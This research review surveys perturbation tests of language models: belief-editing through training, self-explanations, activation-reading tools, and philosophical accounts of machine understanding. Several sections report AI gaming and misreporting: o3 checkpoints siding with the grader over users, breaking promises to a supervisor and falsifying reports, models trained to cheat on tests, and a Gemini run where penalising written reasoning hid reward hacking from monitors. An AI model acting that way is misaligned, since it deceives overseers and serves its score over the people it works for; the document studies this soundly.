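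Schoen's results are better evidence about o3 because they compare different consequences under the same prompt. They show that the consequences mattered, though confusion may have added to their effect in Gerson and Aditya's version. Schoen claims only that confusion is not the whole explanation, not that o3 wanted to preserve itself. The case for confusion is stronger for R1, whose written reasoning repeatedly showed uncertainty about what the researchers wanted. The researchers did not have o3's full reasoning.

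### Changing beliefs by training

In all these experiments, the edited fact was in the prompt, where a model could doubt it or recognise it as part of a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead used training to change what a model believed. The aim was to measure reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work, for example during training. A model whose goal is a high score and a model whose goal is to help the user will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful work.

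A prompt can test whether a model is trying to please the user or the grader by saying that they want different things, but a capable model may recognize the test. When the researchers tried this, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. It could have done so out of loyalty to the user or because it guessed that the evaluators would reward loyalty. OpenAI had a related problem with models late in training. The models' reasoning about how they were being graded became so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the models thought they were in a test.

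Højmark and colleagues put the information into thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents, then trained models on them. The documents described what the grader and other people preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models could not copy the behaviour. The researchers trained one copy of each model to believe that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, and a second copy to believe the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

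Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences forces the model to choose which of them to please. If the experiment changed only the model's belief about the grader, a model that learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and adopt them to please the users. Models made this kind of inference in early experiments.

If *R*₁ is the rate of double quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the rate when the users do, the measure is

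Δ = log[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − log[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive value means the model tends to side with the grader. A value of zero may mean that it ignores both or gives them equal weight.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right target, but on three of four tests it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had not fully learned to put users first, since the original model already favoured the grader.

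They then tested versions of o3 saved at four points during its training. Unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, these versions had not received safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. Choices within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to learned beliefs in general.

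The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| **Early version of o3** | 40% | 24% |
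| **Late version of o3** | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the difference between the versions. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version. The late version's honesty in one condition is therefore weak evidence that it would be honest if it thought the grader wanted something else.

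Training models to cheat on programming tests also made them side more with the grader. For one coding preference, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained both models to cheat, and the documents about the grader did not mention the cheating methods the models had learned.

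Training avoids some of the weaknesses of editing a prompt. The model doesn't read an implausible statement just before it acts, so it has less reason to reject the statement or to suspect a test. The two copies also receive the same task, so its length, tone or layout can't explain why they behave differently.

But the documents can have side effects. After training on the honesty documents, the early version broke its promise much less often, whichever belief it had learned. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing two copies trained on similar documents removes only the side effects that both sets share. Højmark and colleagues matched the sets for length and number of documents, but did not broadly check whether the training had changed the models in unrelated ways.

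A finding of no effect is also hard to interpret, because a model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it during a task. The researchers had to revise their documents and training methods many times before the beliefs reliably affected behaviour. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single training run. Outsiders can seldom train a commercial model this way, so they will usually still have to edit the prompt.

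## Comparing perturbation results with models' explanations and internal activity

Perturbation tests take time and money because they run the model hundreds of times for every edit. So far, neither asking the model what influenced its decision nor reading its internal activity while it decides has reliably replaced these runs, although training can make a model's reports about itself more accurate.

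### Asking what would reverse a decision

Suppose the refund agent refuses a refund for a kettle returned after 41 days, and the customer asks what would have changed the decision. The most useful answer is "a return at 30 days", because it gives the smallest change that works. "A return at 38 days" is false, and "a return on the day of delivery" is true, but the customer would learn little about the deadline from it.

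In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) put this kind of question to seven models. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease, using two to four facts about each. Every task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for all of them and work out which changes would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model to edit each case so that its own prediction would have been the opposite.

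Without further instructions, the models proposed edits that nearly always worked but were far too large. To measure the size of an edit, Mayne and colleagues divided the change in each fact by that fact's full range and averaged the results. Adding two bedrooms to a house, on a scale from one to five, counts as 2/4 for bedrooms and zero for the other three facts, or 0.125 overall. The excess distance is

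*d*(original, proposed) − *d*(original, nearest case that works).

OpenAI's o3 reversed its prediction every time, but its average excess was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest allowed house in 46 percent of cases.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, most proposed edits failed. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 2.9 percent of the time without this instruction and 14.9 percent with it.

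Across 50 rewordings of the income task, 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures. In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four cases, so trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain its failures either. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a version of DeepSeek's R1 never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Newer models may do better, but a real refund request contains many more facts than these tasks did.

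### Stated and measured weights

A model's explanations might still roughly reflect which facts affect its choices. In the hotel experiment, the models explained each recommendation in one or two sentences, so Baig and colleagues could compare how often the explanations mentioned a feature with how much that feature affected the choices. They calculated a feature's importance by dividing its largest effect by the sum of the largest effects of all eight features. The top guest rating added 31.65 points out of a total of 88.73, so ratings had an importance of 35.7 percent.

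The two rankings agreed moderately well, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85 across the 12 models. With eight features, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the evidence for any one model is often weak. But chance is unlikely to explain positive correlations in all 12.

No model mentioned a hotel's place in the list in more than 0.7 percent of its reasons, although place had an importance of 4.1 percent. The models also rarely mentioned the number of reviews, which had an importance of 9.4 percent. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55 percent of its reasons, although brand had an importance of 2.0 percent. This mismatch may be smaller than the figures suggest, because the 2.0 percent is an average over all the models and brand may have influenced this model's choices more. A model can also mention that a hotel is independent just to describe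 it.

The models normally named the hotel before giving the reason. When the researchers reversed the order, no feature's effect changed by more than 0.8 points, so explaining first did not make the models choose differently.

### Reporting weights that researchers had instilled

Common sense could produce much of this agreement, since anyone would guess that ratings and prices matter. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed that possibility by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. For example, "Macbeth" chose between flats that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. The researchers drew a weight *w* between −100 and +100 for each feature at random, and the character always chose the option with the higher total

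*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is the option's value on one feature. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Afterwards, the researchers estimated from 50 new choices per character what weights each model was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them.

The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the ones the models were using.

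| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost uncorrelated with these weights, so the trained models can't have relied on common sense. A correlation of 0.54 still means that the reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, and at 0.74 they account for about 55 percent. The true agreement is probably somewhat better, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

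In the further training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This training also helped with decisions the researchers had never taught, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Common sense may have contributed, because the models were using their ordinary assumptions about what people like.

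Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. A model trained to choose as Macbeth does may also have learned to describe Macbeth's preferences, without examining how it makes its choices. That would not matter to a user who wants to know how the refund agent weighs lateness against damage, as long as the agent's reports were accurate. But nobody can know whether they are accurate without also measuring the agent's choices.

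### What written reasoning leaves out

Training can make the reasoning a model writes before a decision less trustworthy, even though such reasoning might seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

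Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

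If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often its reasoning contained suspicious words would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The experiment was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

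Reasoning can also be incomplete without such a penalty. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always picked it and attributed the choice to the show's popularity in its reasoning. When researchers moved the show to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Reasoning can also include sentences that have little effect on what a model does, as Macar and colleagues found in *Thought Branches* when a model wrote about its own survival.

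### Finding causes in ordinary conversations

The *Phineas and Ferb* example comes from CHIVE, an automated system for running perturbation tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present CHIVE in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Earlier studies of explanations usually added a cause to the prompt, such as a hint about the answer, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. CHIVE instead takes ordinary prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and looks for causes already in them.

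1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. An agent tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit it collects another 30 answers, and a separate model applies the fixed question to them.
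4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the system discards weak cases.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some code. The code picked a whole number from 0 to 9 and added 2, so the result could range from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only one of 30 answers. Changing only "min" to "offset" cut the error rate to about 7 percent, and changing only "max" to "a" cut it to about 17 percent, so the mistake depended mainly on the two names appearing together. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference.

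A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the model under study. Rerunning the model is already cheap for short prompts, but it costs much more for agents whose tasks take many steps.

### Predicting the result from internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity can predict the effect of an edit. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by 15 or less. They left out the edits in between because, with 30 answers each for the original and edited conversations, the difference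 can have a standard error of up to 13 points.

Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times. All three read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into features with short labels. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Guessing would score 0.5.

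| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools did affect the predictions, though. From the conversation alone, Opus correctly identified 73 percent of the effective edits and 74 percent of the ineffective ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, it identified 63 and 81 percent, because the descriptions made it more likely to predict no effect. Its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

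The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 effective edits. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and it chose a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the setting would have no effect. Without the descriptions, Opus had noticed where the name came from and predicted correctly.

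The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where an investigator had to discover a secret habit that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a habit shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The causes that CHIVE finds are ordinary parts of the prompt, so detecting them in the activations adds little.

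They note several limits to the result. Anyone who can run a model can test these edits directly, so the tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when researchers suspect that a model recognised a test without mentioning it. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces. The predictors could read the activations but not change them, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, because some effects may be impossible to predict. In a summary of the study for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

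### Training models to predict themselves

Training on the results of the experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour, using about 37,000 questions for the first model and 40,000 for the second. Both models improved substantially on new investigations and predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

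The researchers also tested the models on planted hints, which the training had not included. In some cases a user asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave an opinion. In others an exam question came with a hint, such as a professor's answer. The models had to judge whether they would have answered differently without the opinion or hint. They would have in half of the cases, so a model's accuracy is the average of how often it was right when the opinion or hint had changed its answer and how often it was right when its answer had stayed the same.

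| Model predicting its own answers | Task | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Opinions | 50.0% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam hints | 50.0% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opinions | 50.0% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam hints | 59.0% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always predicted that its answer would change, while the larger one usually predicted no change. Even after training, the larger model under-reported influences on its answers, identifying only 11 percent of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer.

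The improvement doesn't seem to come from a model's special access to its own workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An earlier study of planted hints found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, so the question is not settled. But the newer result suggests that a shop could get equally good predictions by training a separate model on the refund agent's past experiments.

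When models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words, their explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific edits that often would not have worked.

### Tracing a flip inside the model

Internal activity may still help explain a flip that an experiment has found. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, gave three small open models 677 maths word problems, each in its original form and in an edited form that changed either the characters' names or the way numbers were written, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the edited one.

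| | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Right answers restored by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

Patching means copying internal activity from the run on the original problem into the run on the edited one. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers copied the activity for the affected words one layer at a time to see whether this restored the correct answer. They concluded that Llama's failures involve a narrow set of layers, while the other two models' failures involve layers throughout the network.

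That conclusion is uncertain. Copying the activity for all the changed words at the earliest layer should nearly recreate the original problem, which the model had solved, so it is surprising that this restored none of 60 answers. The procedure may have matched up prompts of different lengths incorrectly.

Han and colleagues also tried to predict flips by measuring how a model's internal activity on the two versions of a problem diverged from layer to layer. Their best measure for each model had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.68, only modestly better than guessing. It also requires the model to process the edited problem, so it saves little computation compared with letting the model finish its answer. Attempts to repair the models corrected at most 12 percent of Llama's failures and at most 7 percent of the other models'.

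The study covers only small models and two kinds of edit. It examined internal activity only at the point where the model gives its answer, so it could miss errors earlier in the working. Solving a maths problem also differs from choosing between options, so the results may not apply to an agent deciding on a refund.

### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the refund agent refuses a refund for a damaged kettle returned after 41 days and gives lateness as the reason, but still refuses when the experimenter changes 41 days to 12. The explanation may be false, or damage may be enough for a refusal on its own. As in the funding-email case, the experimenter has to combine edits to find out, and can do so here by repeating both versions with an undamaged kettle.

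An input can also affect a choice without appearing in the model's explanation. If moving a product up the list makes an agent choose it, position matters, even if the agent gives a sensible reason that doesn't mention it. The agent may be unable to detect this effect, so the omission isn't evidence of deception, and asking for a better explanation is unlikely to help.

Finding internal activity that represents lateness is weaker evidence than either experiment, since the late date in the prompt may be enough to activate the concept. Changing the activity and observing the decision is much more informative, but this is itself a perturbation test. Karvonen and Marks did this when they neutralised the pattern for race in hiring models.

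Explanations and internal readings are more useful for deciding which edits to try, although a strong model may be able to suggest the same edits without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to help find the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

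A reading of the model's internal activity may be the best evidence available when no clean edit can isolate a suspected cause, such as an unspoken belief that the situation is a test. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that researchers who report such a reading also state what someone could have concluded from the conversation alone.

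## What the results say about whether a model understands its situation

Suppose the refund agent approves returns up to day 30, refuses them from day 31 on, and treats rude and polite customers the same. Whether this behavior shows that the agent understands the rule depends on what understanding is.

A model understands a situation, in a modest sense, if its decision depends on the right facts in the right way, including in new cases. For the refund agent, the right facts are the dates, and the right way is to refuse once the gap between them exceeds the deadline. A new case might be a shop with a 23-day deadline. This kind of understanding comes in degrees and is specific to a subject, so an agent can be good at applying deadlines but very bad at judging damage.

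This definition doesn't require consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", from the human kind that comes with a body and experience. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat conscious experience as an extra requirement that people may or may not add. The requirement is most appealing for subjects such as grief, since someone who has never felt grief may not fully understand it. Applying a refund deadline doesn't seem to require any feeling, and a perturbation test couldn't detect one.

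The definition is close to one that Chen and colleagues attribute to the philosopher James Woodward, in which understanding how a system works means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. A perturbation test changes the input and records the model's decision, but it doesn't show whether the model could have predicted that decision. Models are often bad at naming the edits that would reverse their own choices.

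*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a long dispute over whether models have human-like abilities or only match shallow patterns. Perturbation results are relevant to this dispute, but how much they can settle depends on what one thinks behaviour can show.

### Behaviour as the test of understanding

In 1976 the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a robot that behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a human language. He wrote that we could attribute to it knowledge of what the language means "with as much right as to a human speaker", whatever went on inside it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) quotes the passage as a view to be refuted. Everyday practice supports Dummett's view. A shop manager who wants to know whether a new employee understands the refund policy judges by how the employee handles a few cases. On this view,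 an agent that is both responsive and invariant over a wide enough range of cases understands the policy, and there is nothing further to find out.

A weaker version is that behaviour is only the best evidence of understanding. The difference matters in an example from *Machine understanding*, where Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores past measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. EQUATION calculates the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and gets 76 percent right because it ignores air resistance. If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But only EQUATION can give an answer for times that aren't in LOOK-UP's table, so even someone who cares only about behaviour can prefer it if new cases count.

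In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should start from behaviour and use internal evidence to support it. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. They doubt that probes, small programs trained to read a fact off a model's internal activity, can detect this difference, but changing the stakes and observing how the model behaves might.

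Suppose the refund agent takes one customer's word that a $20 kettle is unused, but doesn't take another's word that a $2,000 coffee machine is unused. It may have acted on the claim about the kettle without believing it. Or it may believe both customers equally and be more careful with the coffee machine because a mistake would cost more. The experimenter could separate these explanations by asking the agent in other runs how probable each claim is.

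### Failures on altered problems

Researchers who suspect memorisation test models on altered versions of familiar problems. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared standard tasks with variants that changed an assumption, for example by rotating the layout in a spatial task. The models did much worse on the variants, though usually better than chance. GPT-4 mostly passed a separate check that it understood the changed assumption, so misreading can't explain much of its drop in accuracy. The models that kept defecting in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma fit the same pattern. But doing better than chance is evidence of some general ability, so these results suggest a mixture of reasoning and recall.

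A similar failure appears in more recent models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an invented world in which quantities from four different domains all decay at the same rate. Three leading models had five attempts each to work out the rule and then use it, and none of the 15 attempts passed every stage. Claude worked out the rule in four of its five attempts but never passed the third stage. Typically, a model named the decay correctly and then calculated the answer with a relation from ordinary physics instead of the rule it had just stated. But the pass mark was strict and the sample was small. A model that passed 18 percent of the time would fail 15 attempts in a row about one time in twenty.

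Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a model can pass an exam without understanding the subject. An interpretation of a concept labels every possible use of it as valid or invalid. A keystone is a small set of questions chosen so that any person whose interpretation is correct on those questions is correct on every other use too. Exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, they can answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other uses wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

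In a test of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged about 28 percent of examples (guessing would misjudge 50 percent) and failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to write or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. When a model also classified a few examples correctly, it was only modestly more likely to succeed later.

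*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the study tested no people. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, which is weaker evidence than a test. The reply also says the published error rates are doubled, and halves them all. Halving is right for classification, but the study did not double the rates for writing and editing, so the 40 percent figure stands. The reply acknowledges that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation. The models tested are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the method of asking a model for a rule and then testing whether it follows that rule still works.

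### When a lapse is only a lapse

People who know a rule also break it by accident. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose the thread of a long sentence with several nested clauses, but neither failure shows ignorance of English grammar. Similarly, babies drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

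Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that the difference was not due to his vocal tract.

Firestone writes mainly about image recognition, but the argument also applies to perturbation tests. Rewording a choice about risk changes what many people choose, but nobody concludes that those people don't understand the choice. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. A study that tests models without a human comparison runs that risk. The comparison can also favour the models, as it did when sympathy swayed federal judges but not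 GPT-4o.

This defence can excuse any failure, so it is useful only if the person making it names the obstacle and predicts what will happen without it. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves late returns when it must answer in one word. A shop that has to use the one-word version will lose the same money whatever the cause, but an experimenter can investigate the cause by letting the agent write out the dates first. If the errors disappear, the agent could apply the rule all along, but if they persist even with clear instructions, room to reason and a calculator, it probably couldn't.

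### The machine that looks everything up

Block argues that even perfect behaviour is not enough to show intelligence. He imagines a huge team of programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. When a user types sentence A, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. After the user types C, it does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. More perturbation tests wouldn't reveal this, since the list already contains a sensible reply to every edit.

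One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but anyone who learned his method would stop calling him a genius. Our ordinary idea of intelligence therefore already takes some account of how people produce their behaviour. Block also denies that his view is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. Martians could think in a completely different way and still be intelligent, as long as they weren't looking up the answers. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's way of using language is enough to show that it isn't intelligent, without reference to its inner workings.

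Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if a user had only 1,000 things to say at each of 30 turns, it would have to list 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Similarly, refund requests that vary in ten ways, with 100 possibilities each, produce 10²⁰ cases, far too many to store. An agent that decides freshly drawn cases correctly is therefore not looking them up. Block's argument still leaves a practical worry, which is that the agent may rely on shortcuts that work in most of the cases drawn.

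### Signs of understanding inside a model

Researchers can now look for such shortcuts directly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three levels of internal organisation that count as understanding. At the lowest level, a model represents something as the same thing across different forms, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. At the next level, it connects these representations into facts and tracks changes. At the highest level, it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

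Their best example of keeping track is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the position is hard to infer from the moves. Researchers left every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data, and the model still produced legal moves in those games. They also found an internal record of the board. When they changed the colour of a disc in that record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is a perturbation test inside the model, and a lookup table of move sequences would fail it.

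In the last moves of a game, the same model relied less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were enough by then. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) build on such findings to argue that a language model contains many mechanisms of uneven quality, which work in parallel and can support or overrule one another. For example, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the answer ends in 5, and got 95. In GPT-2, twenty searches for the mechanism behind one task found several that had little in common, each sufficient for the task.

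A model can reach the right answer through a poor shortcut, or give a wrong answer because something else overrode a sound procedure. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model understands a task to the extent that it has sound mechanisms for the task, uses them when it should, and bases its output on them. A refund agent that compares dates correctly but also tends to placate rude customers would understand the deadline only to the extent that the date comparison, rather than the tendency to placate, determines its decisions.

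In one medical case, the model did use a sound mechanism. Researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked what other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer to an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When they suppressed that representation, the model suggested decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence about one answer, but finding a general procedure supports broader trust. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses the same group of 28 neurons to add numbers, hours, weekdays and months. All these cases involve small or older models and short tasks, though, and nobody has traced a long refund case in this way.

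### Flips in close choices

A cosmetic flip is weak evidence of misunderstanding if the model was nearly indifferent to begin with. Suppose a shopping agent chooses between two identical kettles, one of which carries a "best seller" label and costs *g* percent more. Let the log odds of choosing the labelled kettle be

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *c* − *sg*,

where *c* is the pull of the label and *s* is the agent's sensitivity to price. Take two agents with *c* = 1. At equal prices, both choose the labelled kettle 73 percent of the time. If *s* is 0.5, the label stops winning once the kettle costs *c*/*s* = 2 percent more. If *s* is 0.05, it goes on winning until the kettle costs 20 percent more. A test at equal prices would miss this difference. A test that reported only the 2 and 20 percent would suggest that the label has ten times the pull on the second agent, when that agent just cares less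 about price.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) includes a control for this, with two identical, unlabeled products where only the price gap varies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B split their choices evenly when the prices were equal and almost never picked the product that cost 10 percent more. Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted to price. GPT-4o would still pay more than 10 percent extra for some labels, so those labels must have strongly influenced its choices. A flip counts most against understanding when a cosmetic or minor cue outweighs a fact that otherwise strongly affects the model's choices, such as price here.

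### Stability with and without a positive control

Stability is just as easy to misread, because a rigid agent is stable too. Suppose that of 1,000 refund agents, 400 apply the deadline, 400 are rigid and give everyone the same answer, and 200 apply the deadline to polite customers but give in to rude ones. An invariance test makes the customer rude. The first two groups each pass it 90 percent of the time, and the third passes 10 percent of the time. A positive control changes a polite customer's return from 12 days to 41. Rigid agents pass it 5 percent of the time, and the other two groups each pass 95 percent of the time. Assume that the two test results are independent within each group.

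| | All agents | Pass invariance test | Pass positive control | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the deadline | 400 | 360 | 380 | 342 |
| Same answer for everyone | 400 | 360 | 20 | 18 |
| Give in to rudeness | 200 | 20 | 190 | 19 |
| **Share that apply the deadline** | **40%** | **49%** | **64%** | **90%** |

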